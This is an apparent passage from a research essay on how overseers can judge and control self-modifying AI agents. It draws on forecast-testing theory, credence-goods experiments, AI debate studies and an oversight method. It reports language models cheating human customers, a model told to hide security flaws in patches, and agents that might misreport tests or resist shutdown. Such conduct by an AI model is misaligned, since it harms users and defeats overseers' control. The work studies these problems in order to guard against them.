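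### Delegating every decision

Dorst and colleagues assume that the expert uses the overseer's goals. Herrmann and colleagues allow the agent's goals, as well as its beliefs, to differ from the overseer's. They consider an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain of its own beliefs and values. They prove that an overseer should let this agent make every choice in a sufficiently rich range only if the agent shares every preference between acts that the overseer would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values.

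This requirement amounts to near-perfect alignment, and it applies even when the agent is a transparent reasoner that follows the rules of probability. Herrmann and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with opaque systems. Their theorem does not cover modest agents, which are uncertain what their own opinions are, so it leaves open how closely a modest agent's values would have to match the overseer's.

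Delegating a narrower set of decisions requires less agreement. Suppose an overseer thinks rain is 50% likely and can buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price they don't yet know. The agent will say either 60% or 40%. The overseer believes the agent is far too cautious, and that it always rains when the agent says 60% and never when the agent says 40%. The overseer should let the agent decide, whatever the price. They will still sometimes disagree with the agent. For example, if the price is 90 cents and the agent says 60%, the overseer would want to buy but the agent would refuse.

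Whether delegation is worthwhile then depends on whether the agent's extra knowledge outweighs the difference between its values and the overseer's. In an example from the 2025 version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain a loss of $5, a gain of $3 or a gain of $8. If she always opens it, she gains $2 on average. Bob learns one amount that is not in the box. If he shared Alice's values, his decisions would earn her about $2.33 on average. But Bob is equally likely to value opening the box at $4 more or $3 less than Alice does, so his decisions earn her only about $1.92, and she should decide for herself even though he knows more.

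Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the range of decisions it can face. If Bob judges no better than Alice but can open two good boxes that are closed to her, she may gain by delegating to him. Greater reach can also do harm, since the agent may be able to manipulate people or may face high-stakes negotiations that no human would enter.

An agent allowed to rewrite itself however it likes also decides what its successors will be able to do, so giving it that permission comes close to delegating every decision to it. Approving one specific rewrite requires much less trust.

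### How someone who knows nothing can pass a test

An overseer might decide how far to trust an agent's probabilities by testing them. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. But calibration alone does not show knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. Both are perfectly calibrated, although one correctly alternates between 100% and 0% while the other forecasts 50% every day.

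Someone who knows nothing about the weather can still make calibrated forecasts. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can be badly miscalibrated, because it might rain exactly on the days when the rule gives a chance below 50%. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can avoid this. The forecasts and the observed frequencies end up arbitrarily close, whatever the weather does.

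A cleverer test does not solve the problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and is unlikely to fail someone who states the true probabilities. Suppose it passes such a person at least 95% of the time. Then an ignorant forecaster also has a way to pass at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of outcomes. The argument treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature:

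1. The forecaster wants to pass, and Nature chooses the outcomes to make the forecaster fail. Either may choose at random.
2. Suppose Nature has to go first and reveal the probabilities with which it will choose each sequence of outcomes. The forecaster can simply announce the daily probabilities that follow from these. They are then the true probabilities, so the forecaster passes at least 95% of the time.
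3. The minimax theorem says that in a game like this, going first is no disadvantage to a player who can randomise. The forecaster can therefore guarantee the same 95% without knowing what Nature will do.

The third step works the same way as in a game where one player hides a coin in one hand and the other guesses which hand it is in. A guesser who knew the hider's habits could win at least half the time, but even one who knows nothing about them can guarantee a 50% chance of winning by tossing another coin to choose a hand.

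A long record of plausible probabilities may therefore show only that an agent is good at passing the test. The theorem is less of a problem for the records Goldman had in mind, because it applies to tests that anyone who states the true probabilities must pass, including someone who truthfully says 50% every day. An overseer can instead require correct predictions, such as the day of an eclipse, but this stricter test will reject honest experts on matters that nobody can predict with certainty.

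Collecting more data does not help either. Shmaya (2008) proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass essentially any test that uses only the announced forecasts and the actual outcomes, even a test that never ends. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, note that some tests catch every ignorant forecaster, but these must use forecasts for situations that never arose. An overseer could get such forecasts from a program by running it on invented histories. However, the known tests of this kind are impractical, because some set no limit on how long a verdict may take.

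Knowing something about the events makes testing easier. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a test that catches ignorant forecasters if the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. An agent that keeps changing itself is unlikely to produce such outcomes, since the order of its versions matters.

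### Comparing several forecasters

An overseer can also compare forecasters by the probability each gave to what actually happened. In the place where it rains every other day, the forecaster who says 100% and 0% gives the actual weather over ten days a probability of 1. The forecaster who always says 50% gives it a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Ten days are enough to tell the two apart this way, although a calibration test never would.

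Randomising does not defeat this comparison. Suppose that one forecaster, the expert, states the true probabilities. Each day, the overseer divides the probability that a rival has given to the whole sequence of outcomes so far by the probability that the expert has given it. The expected value of this ratio never exceeds 1, whatever the rival does, so the rival has at most a 1% chance of ever being ahead by a factor of 100.

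The method assumes that at least one forecaster knows the true probabilities. If none does, the overseer can find only the least inaccurate one. The method also assumes that the forecasters differ, so it is less useful with an agent and its copies. If two copies always give the same forecasts, the ratio stays at 1 and the overseer learns nothing from comparing them. An overseer who puts rival AI advisers before a judge has the same reason to want advisers that don't share a program.

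### Tests that take too much computing to fake

Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster has a way to pass, but not that the forecaster could carry it out in a reasonable time. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) designed tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by doing an enormous amount of computing.

In one test, the overseer reads the outcomes, a string of zeros and ones, as a code for a large number followed by other numbers. If the other numbers are the large number's prime factors, the overseer checks what probability the forecaster gave them after seeing the large number. The forecaster fails if this was below, say, 1%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will rarely fail, because failing would require an event with a true probability below 1%. But an ignorant forecaster must give the correct factors a probability of at least 1% for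 any large number that might appear. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing a few hundred random guesses from the forecasts and multiplying each one out. Nobody knows how to factor large numbers quickly, so an ignorant forecaster probably can't pass. To run the test, the overseer only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime.

A forecaster without knowledge can pass a second, even harder test only if it can act as the prover in an interactive proof for any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems whose answers Shamir showed a weak verifier can check. Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasters.

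This reassurance is weaker when the agent has more computing power than its overseer. Fortnow and Vohra also prove that for any limit on a forecaster's computing time, some test catches every ignorant forecaster within that limit. But the test needs somewhat more time than the forecaster has, so an overseer with less time than the agent can't run it. The factoring and PSPACE tests take little enough computing time for an overseer to run, but they catch only forecasters who cannot do the hard calculation. Solving every problem in PSPACE is probably beyond any agent that people could build. The factoring test is less secure, because it relies on nobody having found a fast way to factor.

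How useful these tests are also depends on what the overseer wants forecast. Every agent passes the factoring test if the outcomes don't contain a number and its factors, and a record of whether an agent's modifications caused harm almost certainly won't. For ordinary events, an ignorant agent may need far less computing power to look well informed. If it gains computing power by rewriting itself, it may start to pass tests it used to fail, even though it has learned nothing about the events it forecasts.

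## What keeps experts honest when clients cannot check their work

A test can show how much a forecaster knows, but a mechanic who knows what is wrong with a car may still cheat its owner. People keep using mechanics, so something must limit the cheating. Economists have measured how well several safeguards work, and some of their experiments now use language models as the experts.

### Three ways to cheat

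A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give the example of a car owner at a garage, who can tell whether the car runs afterwards but not which repair it needed. The mechanic can cheat in three ways:

- Overtreatment is doing too much, such as replacing parts that still worked.
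- Undertreatment is doing too little, so that the owner pays and the car still doesn't run properly.
- Overcharging is billing for work not done, such as a new filter that the mechanic never fitted.

An agent that maintains its own code could likewise rewrite ten modules when only one was faulty, leave the fault in place, or report tests it never ran.

### Two safeguards in theory

In the model that Dulleck and colleagues use, a customer is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the seller can tell which. Solving the problem is worth 10 points to the customer. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. The seller posts a price for each treatment, in whole points, and the customer decides whether to buy. If they don't trade, each gets 1.6 points.

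Without safeguards, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the high price. The treatment then has an even chance of solving the customer's problem, so it is worth 5 points on average, and the customer will pay at most 3. At that price the seller earns only 1 point and would rather not trade. The market collapses, although honest trade would leave both better off.

Liability requires the seller to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. The seller can still overcharge, and customers expect this. But they are now sure of getting their 10 points, so they will pay up to 8. The seller's costs average 4, which leaves a profit of 4.

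Verifiability means that customers can see which treatment the seller provided, so the seller can't overcharge by billing for a different one. In theory it also ends the other two kinds of cheating, because the seller can post prices of 6 and 10 and earn 4 points from either treatment. Customers can work out that such a seller has no reason to choose the wrong one.

### What happened in the laboratory

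Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 students, in groups of four sellers and four customers who played 16 rounds for money. They ran every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition, which made 16 versions of the market. These are the results without reputation or competition:

| | No safeguard | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
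| Possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Big problems undertreated | 53% | Ruled out | 60% | Ruled out |
| Cheap treatments billed at the high price | 88% | 75% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability did not significantly affect trade or the gains from it. Sellers priced both treatments to be equally profitable only about 4% of the time. Even then, they gave the expensive treatment to 40% of customers who needed the cheap one.

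Dulleck and colleagues think that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 points from either treatment. A customer with a small problem gains 6 points from the cheap treatment but only 2 from the expensive one, so a seller can equalize their earnings by overtreating, without losing any points. Removing an expert's financial reason to cheat therefore does not guarantee honest work. But 27% of the sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds when nothing made them do so.

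In this experiment, reputation meant that customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With no other safeguard, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but sellers undertreated just as often. Customers earned an average of 0.75 points a round, less than half what they would have earned by not trading. They knew only their own history with each seller, and a customer with a small problem never finds out how the seller would have handled a big one.

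Under competition, customers could choose among four sellers. Without other safeguards, this raised trade to 73% and lowered the average price paid from 7.1 points to 5.4, but sellers undertreated 73% of big problems and the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains. Adding liability raised that share to 92%. Evidence from real garages is more favourable to competition. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, which uses the German Automobile Association's checks on repair shops, finds that stronger competition lowers a garage's incentive to defraud its customers.

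Liability succeeded in this experiment under rules that kept sellers from choosing a treatment that would fail, not through fines or lawsuits. The experimenters could enforce these rules because they knew which problem each customer had. Outside the laboratory, as Dulleck and colleagues note, a court may be unable to tell whether a patient is still in pain, and a bad result may be the customer's own fault. A liable seller who is unsure of the diagnosis also has a reason to overtreat.

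### Taxi rides and computer repairs

Experts in real markets adjust their cheating to what they think the client knows. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent three men on 174 taxi rides in Athens with hidden GPS loggers. On each route, the three left the same taxi stand a minute or two apart for the same destination. One gave the address in Greek, another added in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English.

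Rides averaged 12.9 kilometres, including 1 kilometre of detour. Detours were twice as long for passengers who said they didn't know the city as for the one who didn't say so. Drivers overcharged the English speaker on 19% of rides and the Greek speakers, who would probably know the national tariff, on 7%. A Greek speaker who didn't know the city therefore risked a detour but was fairly unlikely to be overcharged. The published version, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), estimates that not knowing the tariff raises the chance of being overcharged by about 15 percentage points. It finds no effect of a passenger's apparent wealth, although the earlier version found that drivers cheated well-dressed passengers more.

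An overseer who tells an agent which parts of its work nobody can check reveals where it could cheat undetected, just as a taxi passenger who says he is new in town reveals that he may not notice a detour. Random checks across all the work would reveal less about these gaps.

The client's motive to check also mattered in the computer repair study. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes how researchers sent undercover customers to 61 Austrian shops. Each brought a machine with the same planted memory fault and followed the same script, except that half said an insurer would pay. According to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*, repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew about the insurance. When the researchers later asked 15 shops why, most chose the answer that insured customers worry less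 about costs because somebody else pays. Overseers may be in the same position as insured customers if other people would suffer the harm from a change they approve.

### Language models as the experts

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, play the seller in a one-round version of the game with human customers. He told the model that its choices would affect real people's earnings and that its only objective was to maximise the seller's payoff. Without safeguards, it always provided the cheap treatment and charged the high price. About 30% of human sellers in the same game planned to cheat at least one of their four customers.

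The customers seem to have expected this. Without safeguards, 44% to 50% of them bought when the seller was the model, compared with 66% when sellers were human. Liability removed the gap, and both markets then produced about 84% of the highest possible income.

Verifiability failed much as it did in the student experiment. After Erlei gave the model data on 300 human customers' choices, the model posted prices of 4 and 8, which made both treatments equally profitable. These prices attracted more customers, as the theory predicts, but the model gave all of them the cheap treatment even though it gained nothing from this.

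Apart from liability, letting customers see the model's instructions helped most. Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective. When customers could not see the objective, 53% of sellers picked a model told to maximise the seller's payoff. When customers could see it, only 11% did, and 58% picked a model told to maximise the total payoff of both sides. The market's income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. But these customers could trust the stated objective because Erlei controlled the prompts. An overseer who reads an agent's instructions still has to find out whether the agent follows them.

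Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both sellers and customers. Over 16 rounds, customers learned to buy when prices fell, but they did little to punish cheating. When customers could not verify which treatment they had received, sellers with a selfish objective or no objective undertreated at least 87% of big problems. Telling the seller in one sentence to care only about fairness, or to maximise the total payoff, brought this below 7%.

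The other safeguards had inconsistent effects. When sellers had a selfish objective, each group of four customers earned 160 points over the whole game if they could not recognise sellers and 55 if they could, compared with 102 if they had never bought anything. When sellers had no stated objective, recognition raised customers' earnings from 103 to 184. Verifiability cut the gains from trade with these sellers from 47% to 9% when customers could not recognise them. In the corresponding markets with human sellers, the gains were 13% without verifiability and 34% with it.

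In both experiments, the model had instructions to stay in character as a participant, and Erlei and Meub also told it to find a strategy for the game, so some of the cheating may be role-play. The models date from October 2024 and November 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, one sentence changed the models' behavior by an amount that is hard to match in people, whose honesty varies from person to person but does not usually depend on a line in their instructions.

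### Paying for what can be observed

Economists study such problems with the principal-agent model. A principal hires an agent but cannot observe the agent's effort or choices, so the agent's pay has to depend on something the principal can observe, such as the result. In the game above, undertreating a big problem saves the seller 4 points. A fine for failure deters this only if the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery is more than 4. If customers always discover the failure, a fine of 5 is enough. If they discover one failure in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 400, and it will not deter a seller who owns less than that. Larger rewards for visible results may also lead the agent to neglect whatever the principal cannot see.

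An artificial agent's training scores take the place of pay. The economist Robin Hanson argues that research on principals and agents gives little reason to expect the problem to become catastrophic when agents are smarter than the people they work for. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?*, reply that the research is weak evidence either way, because its models seldom cover principals who are unaware of what the agent can do. The laboratory customers, for example, knew that the seller could choose only between two treatments and two prices, so they could work out how a selfish seller would behave and refuse to pay more than 3 points. An overseer cannot set a reward or penalty for an action nobody has thought of.

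*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract, which leaves out some situations that may arise. Almost all contracts between people are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything or describe it in terms a court could enforce. An employee told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law, custom and common sense fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. On this view, better rewards alone won't solve the problem, and designers also need to give the system some access to the norms people use to fill gaps in their agreements.

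### Which safeguards carry over

The overseer has a fairly close counterpart to a duty to repair, which is to keep the agent's old version and restore it if the new one fails an agreed test. This works if somebody can recognise a failure and the damage is reversible. The test also has to suit the change. In the two-box example, the closed box is empty in one run out of ten even when the agent's change was good, so a rule that cancelled the change after one empty box would often be wrong.

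Overseers can also get second opinions from AI agents, more cheaply than patients can from doctors. If one agent diagnoses a fault and a different one repairs it, the diagnosing agent gains nothing by recommending unnecessary work. But copies with the same instructions are no more useful here than they are for confirming an answer. A customer who tries several human sellers has a reasonable chance of finding an honest one. In Erlei and Meub's markets, all four sellers were the same model with the same objective, so customers who left a dishonest seller usually ended up with another dishonest one.

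Personal liability is harder to reproduce for agents. A doctor can lose a licence or savings, but an agent owns nothing, and a fine would fall on the company that built or runs it. The company would then have a reason to be careful, but this would affect the agent only through how the company trains and restricts it. Threatening to switch the agent off would work only if the agent wanted to keep running, and such an agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

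Professional norms restrain some people even when nobody can catch them, as the consistently honest sellers showed. A model can learn similar norms in training, but those norms give an overseer little protection if whoever writes the prompt can replace them with a sentence.

A licence or reputation describes only the version of an agent that earned it. An overseer can keep that licence or reputation accurate by freezing the agent's code and instructions, but this works only while the agent is not allowed to rewrite itself.

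## How well weaker judges assess stronger AI systems

An overseer who can't rely on an agent's incentives can still try to judge its answers. Researchers have tested how well people and weaker models do this, mostly with questions whose answers they already know. In an encouraging early result, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model did much better on difficult tasks than the model did alone or than they did without it. Later experiments made judging harder by having some advisers argue for wrong answers.

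### Judges who cannot see the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well judges could answer reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. In a debate, two experts who had read the story defended opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time. The 19 participants, mostly from a university debate team, served as both experts and judges.

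In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used similar questions but made language models the experts. The expert model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges gave 953 judgements in the test phase.

| Study | Judges | Experts | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
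| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% (of 96) | 84% (of 154) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | Not tested | 80% (of 76) | 78% (of 87) |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate did not help judges in the earlier study when GPT-4 was arguing, partly because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. When a consultant defended a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4 and 60% of the time if it was a person. Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive debaters made a model judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the honest side more, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

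### Why a hidden text suits debate

The judges in these experiments could use the relevant information but didn't have it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a captain sold his ship. The honest debater can quote the sentence in which the captain refuses to sell, and the judge only has to read it. Human debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, which was usually enough. A dishonest consultant has no reason to show the judge the captain's refusal. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the expert.

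The method depends on the judge being able to trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which its answer is right.

A judge who reasons less well than the debaters may have all the facts and still not see what follows from them, and may not be able to follow the opposing debater's reply either. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was chosen at random. Beating consultancy shows little, however, because a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time may be worse than no help. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge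 answer alone.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), uses a fairer comparison. A strong model proposes its own answer to a problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, may agree or disagree. A weaker model sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The problems are 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and 976 programming tasks.

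The table gives the critic's effect on the judge's score, which averages performance on right and wrong answers so that a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the work themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked the work: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
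| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

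The gap in problem-solving ability between the judge and the debater did not determine whether the critic helped. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash gained a lot, even though it solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone and its debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. Qwen3-4B was much closer to its debater, at 52% against 65%, and gained nothing. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairings are too few to show which of these conditions matters more.

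A useful objection gives the judge something small to check, such as one input on which a program fails. Debate did the most to stop judges from approving wrong answers, which is the error an overseer should worry about most when an agent proposes a change to itself.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, though they may matter more during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained on the verdicts of a deliberately weakened judge. Accuracy improved when the judge saw a critique as well as the answer, and improved further when it also saw the first debater's rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge without a rebuttal.

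### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The judges of the science fiction stories had no opinion beforehand, but overseers often will. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The 507 participants, divided among five conditions, judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no text hidden from the judges.

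People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have risen to about 50%. Still, the debaters had only three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judges were not experts.

Weaker language models did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The better models had little room to improve because they already knew most of the answers. Even so, these results are evidence against replacing human judges with cheap models, which the earlier gains with hidden texts had seemed to support.

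Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. Combining people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, and discussion among them added nothing. Panels of models did worse when every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panel contained different models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy. An overseer who wants a second opinion from AI therefore has both experimental and theoretical reasons to avoid using copies of the same model.

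### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how often oversight succeeds as the gap between the stronger system and its overseer widens. They measure the gap in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. The estimates come from four games between stronger and weaker models. They apply to nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, much as in Christiano's amplification scheme.

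When the supervised system was rated 400 points above its overseer, nested oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game. It succeeded 13.5% of the time in Mafia, a game about finding hidden enemies, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fall when the supervised system is even stronger.

These figures are consistent with the large gains that Elasky and colleagues found with a much weaker judge, because a critic can greatly improve a judge who still makes many mistakes. But an overseer who must approve a long series of self-modifications needs a low failure rate at each one, and even the best of these success rates is about 50%. The estimates depend on curves fitted to the games, so they are better evidence that success declines than of how often a real overseer would fail.

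### What it means that a judge was persuaded

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the views of 6,923 participants in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could win cash prizes and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers.

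The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so the experiments could measure influence but not accuracy. A change of mind is not in itself a mistake, since someone who changes their view after learning a relevant fact has judged well. Judges can only benefit from a debate if they sometimes change their minds.

However, participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. So feeling convinced, or feeling that they have learned a lot, gives an overseer little evidence that what they heard was true.

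The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it can say. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

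This helps explain why the results look so different from those of the debate experiments. Each participant heard only one side, as in consultancy, where Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive experts did more harm. Their debates included an opponent to challenge false claims and limited the whole transcript to 900 words. An agent that argues for its own modification with no opponent and no word limit has the same advantages as the AI persuaders. The overseer can remove some of these advantages by limiting the length of the agent's argument and asking a different model to challenge it.

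Waiting before deciding may also help. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An overseer who decides right after the conversation is therefore deciding when its influence is greatest.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Debate tries to improve a judge's verdicts. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, accept that the verdicts will be poor and adjust how much weight they carry. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, an agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score *U*. One action, *a*₀, is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weak overseers then score every action, and the penalty for action *a* is the total difference between their scores for *a* and their scores for the default:

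Δ(*a*) = Σ |*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(*a*₀)|

The agent takes the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), where λ sets how cautious it is. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. But because the penalty ignores the direction of the difference, it also lowers the score of an action they consider much better than the default.

After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the highest acceptable average loss and η sets how fast λ changes. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a bad outcome with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one with a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless outcomes therefore cancel one bad one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes at about one in 20.

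Overman and Bayati prove that after *T* actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*,

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is a level at which the penalty always outweighs any gain in usefulness. Above λ̄, the system takes only the default, which causes no loss, so λ falls again. It can therefore never exceed λ̄ by more than one step. Since λ rises only when losses run above the limit, the total excess loss is bounded, and its effect on the average shrinks as *T* grows. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

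The proof requires a default action that never causes a loss, and overseers whose scores always distinguish other actions from it. The system must also learn what loss each action caused, although the guarantee survives limited delays and some kinds of noise. Even if the overseers' scores are uninformative, the system still meets its limit by choosing the default more often, so meeting the limit is not evidence of good judgement. The benefit of good overseers is that the system can do more useful work while meeting the limit.

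In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. For about half the problems, it was instructed to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw the patches and four random files from the project. Without oversight, the system deployed a flawed patch 55% of the time and solved 29% of the problems. Always using the default, which was the quickest patch, deployed no flawed patches and solved 12%. With a 5% limit, the method deployed flawed patches 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3%.

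The limit worked, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Someone could have ignored them and deployed the thorough patch for one problem in 11, chosen at random, and the default for the rest. By arithmetic, that would also have let through a flaw about 5% of the time and solved about 13.5% of the problems, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the method did. But choosing that fraction would have required knowing the 55% rate in advance, whereas the method adapts to the actual rate.

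A second test, in text adventure games with ethical choices, went better. With a 15% limit, the rate of avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent scored about as well as without oversight. With a 5% limit, the rate fell to 6.2%, slightly over the limit after 100 steps, but the average score fell from 54 to 39.5.

For self-modification, the natural default is to keep the old version. But the harm from a new version may not appear until long after the overseer has approved several more. Overman and Bayati also say that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. A 1% limit would allow one disastrous change in a hundred, and the system can become more cautious only after the disaster.

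### Claims about the agent's own decision procedure

The judges in these studies assessed answers about stories, programs, puzzles and scientific facts, and the researchers could score the verdicts because they had the right answers. None of the studies asked a judge to assess a system's claims about how it makes decisions. To run the same experiment on those claims, researchers would first need an agent whose decision procedure they already knew.

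Some claims about a procedure resemble the programming tasks. If an agent says that its new code leaves money behind only in the two-box situation, a critic can look for another situation where it does so, and the overseer can check by running the code there. A claim about why the agent made a choice is harder to debate because the evidence is in the agent's internal computation. As with the hidden texts, the judge has not read this evidence, but here there may also be nobody who can find the relevant part or quote it in a form the judge understands. A rival model may not be able to read it either, so the honest side could lose the advantage that made debate work so well with hidden texts.

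## Whether an agent's account of its own decision procedure can be checked

If nobody can read an agent's decision procedure, the overseer can still ask the agent to describe it. The agent in the two-box example might say it will leave the visible $1,000 because it follows UDT. The overseer needs to know whether the agent will leave the money, whether UDT is the reason, and whether the description will still be true after the next rewrite. The description can be right on one of these points and wrong on another. For example, someone who says "I don't eat pork because it's unhealthy" may predict their own meals perfectly but be wrong about the reason, which is that they grew up in a family that never served it.

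### People explaining their own choices

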